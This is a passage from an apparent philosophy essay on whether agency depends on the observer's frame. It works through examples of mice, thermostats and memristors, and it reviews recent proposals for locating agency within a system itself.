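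To test whether the mouse adapts to changes between blocks, the experimenter would have to alter something that lasts across blocks. For example, the cheese could always move to the opposite side when a new block begins. A mouse that learned to start each block on the opposite side would have changed its rule on this longer timescale too, while one that kept trying both sides would not. So for any given length of round, the mouse either adapts or does not, but the answer may differ from one length to another.

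### Relative without being subjective

In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a purely "ascriptional" term that describes only how people talk about them. Kagan and colleagues see a similar choice when they argue, against Abel and colleagues, that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it belongs to a perspective and cannot be an objective feature of a system.

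Agency could also be relative in the way that velocity is. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre a second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre a second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are matters of fact, and an observer on the platform can work out both. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may agree once they specify that one means the finished device and the other means the device together with its designers.

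The comparison has limits because physics has an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency and have not yet defined their frames mathematically. Parts of such a rule do exist. Someone who knows that a modeller left out the blueprint can predict that the label "decision" will move to the thermometer. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof about the actor and the critic also links the predictions of a detailed model to those of a simpler one.

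Some results also hold across many choices of variables and timescales. An observer can record the rock's width, its weight or the flow of water, and can define a round as an hour or a year, but widening the pipe will not change the rock. The observer will find a response only by extending the boundary to include something else, such as a current that sorts rocks by size. Describing the difference between the rock and the plumber requires choosing some variables, but the difference does not depend on an arbitrary choice.

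There are also good reasons to reject some frames. Kenton and colleagues require a variable's possible values to cover every outcome without overlapping, and variables to be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A model that included both the price and whether the price is above 5 would break the independence rule, because the price can't change from 4 to 6 while the other variable stays fixed.

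A frame is also of little use if every system gets the same verdict under it. If every change of output counts as adaptation, a parking meter adapts whenever someone inserts a coin, and if no change counts, people never adapt either. A standard under which any goal is acceptable has the same problem.

Judging frames by their predictions excludes more of them. The model without the cheese explained why the mouse reversed its choice when the ice changed, but it also implies that the mouse will keep heading for the right-hand square when the cheese moves to the left. The mouse goes left, and a model that includes the cheese can explain both results. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's emphasis on usefulness could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, but they leave open which principles are defensible. More than one frame may remain, because an engineer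 who repairs thermostats and a historian who studies their design need to predict different things.

### Proposals that rely less on the observer

Several recent papers look for evidence of agency inside the system. Kagan and colleagues measure whether the way a system transforms its inputs changes over time. In simulations, they gave three devices a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and estimated how strongly the output followed the input in overlapping 4-second windows. This strength stayed constant for a simple switch, which they call a thermostat, and settled to a constant for a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. A modified memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity became more responsive as the frequency rose. Only this third device belongs to the class of systems that they think any agent must belong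 to.

Any laboratory could repeat these measurements, but they also depend on the observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues note that a window that is too long can average away real adaptation. They list on/off thermostats as examples of systems without memory and "bang-bang" thermostats as examples of systems with it, although engineers use both names for the same kind of control. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has a little memory, because at 20 degrees its output depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. An observer who never tested it between 19 and 21 degrees would miss this.

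Whether a system's state or its rule is changing also depends on how the system is described. The modified memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to fixed equations. If an observer treats the sensitivity as part of the device's internal state, the device has a memory and a fixed rule, so it falls into the lower class.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) instead argue that a system becomes an agent when it rebuilds the structures that keep it going and this organisation also lets it adjust its interactions with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. They object to calling something an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it tends to return to, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats would all qualify. They include Barandiaran and colleagues in this criticism, which seems unfair because that group's definition already requires norms that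 come from the system itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a set of experimental signs of agency, which they call provisional. Their account also depends partly on the observer, because they say that the causal role of a biological structure can change with the scale and the phenomenon under study.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that methods based on the intentional stance give results that depend on the level of agency the observer assumes. They count the causal procedure among these methods. They want to explain how a system starts an action by itself. In their model, a higher level of organisation sets targets, and feedback moves the physical parts towards them. The higher level must follow its own laws, which the laws of the parts do not determine.

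This is a claim about mechanism, so an observer could not confirm it from behaviour alone. Ohmura and colleagues also take the boundary between the system and its environment as given, so they do not address one of the four choices. Another choice is what to count as "parts". Any real system has to store its current target somewhere physical, and whether the higher level follows its own laws seems to depend on whether the modeller counts that store as a part.

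*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) sets out a rule for choosing the boundary. The modeller starts with a single connected physical system, tries different boundaries and descriptions of its internal states, and keeps the combination that scores highest on two formal measures, one for intelligence and one for consciousness. Two modellers who accepted these measures could independently reach the same boundary, which is better than leaving the choice to taste. But the paper still describes the choice as a "fundamental modelling decision". If one boundary scored higher for intelligence and another for consciousness, the modellers would also have to agree on how much weight to give each measure.
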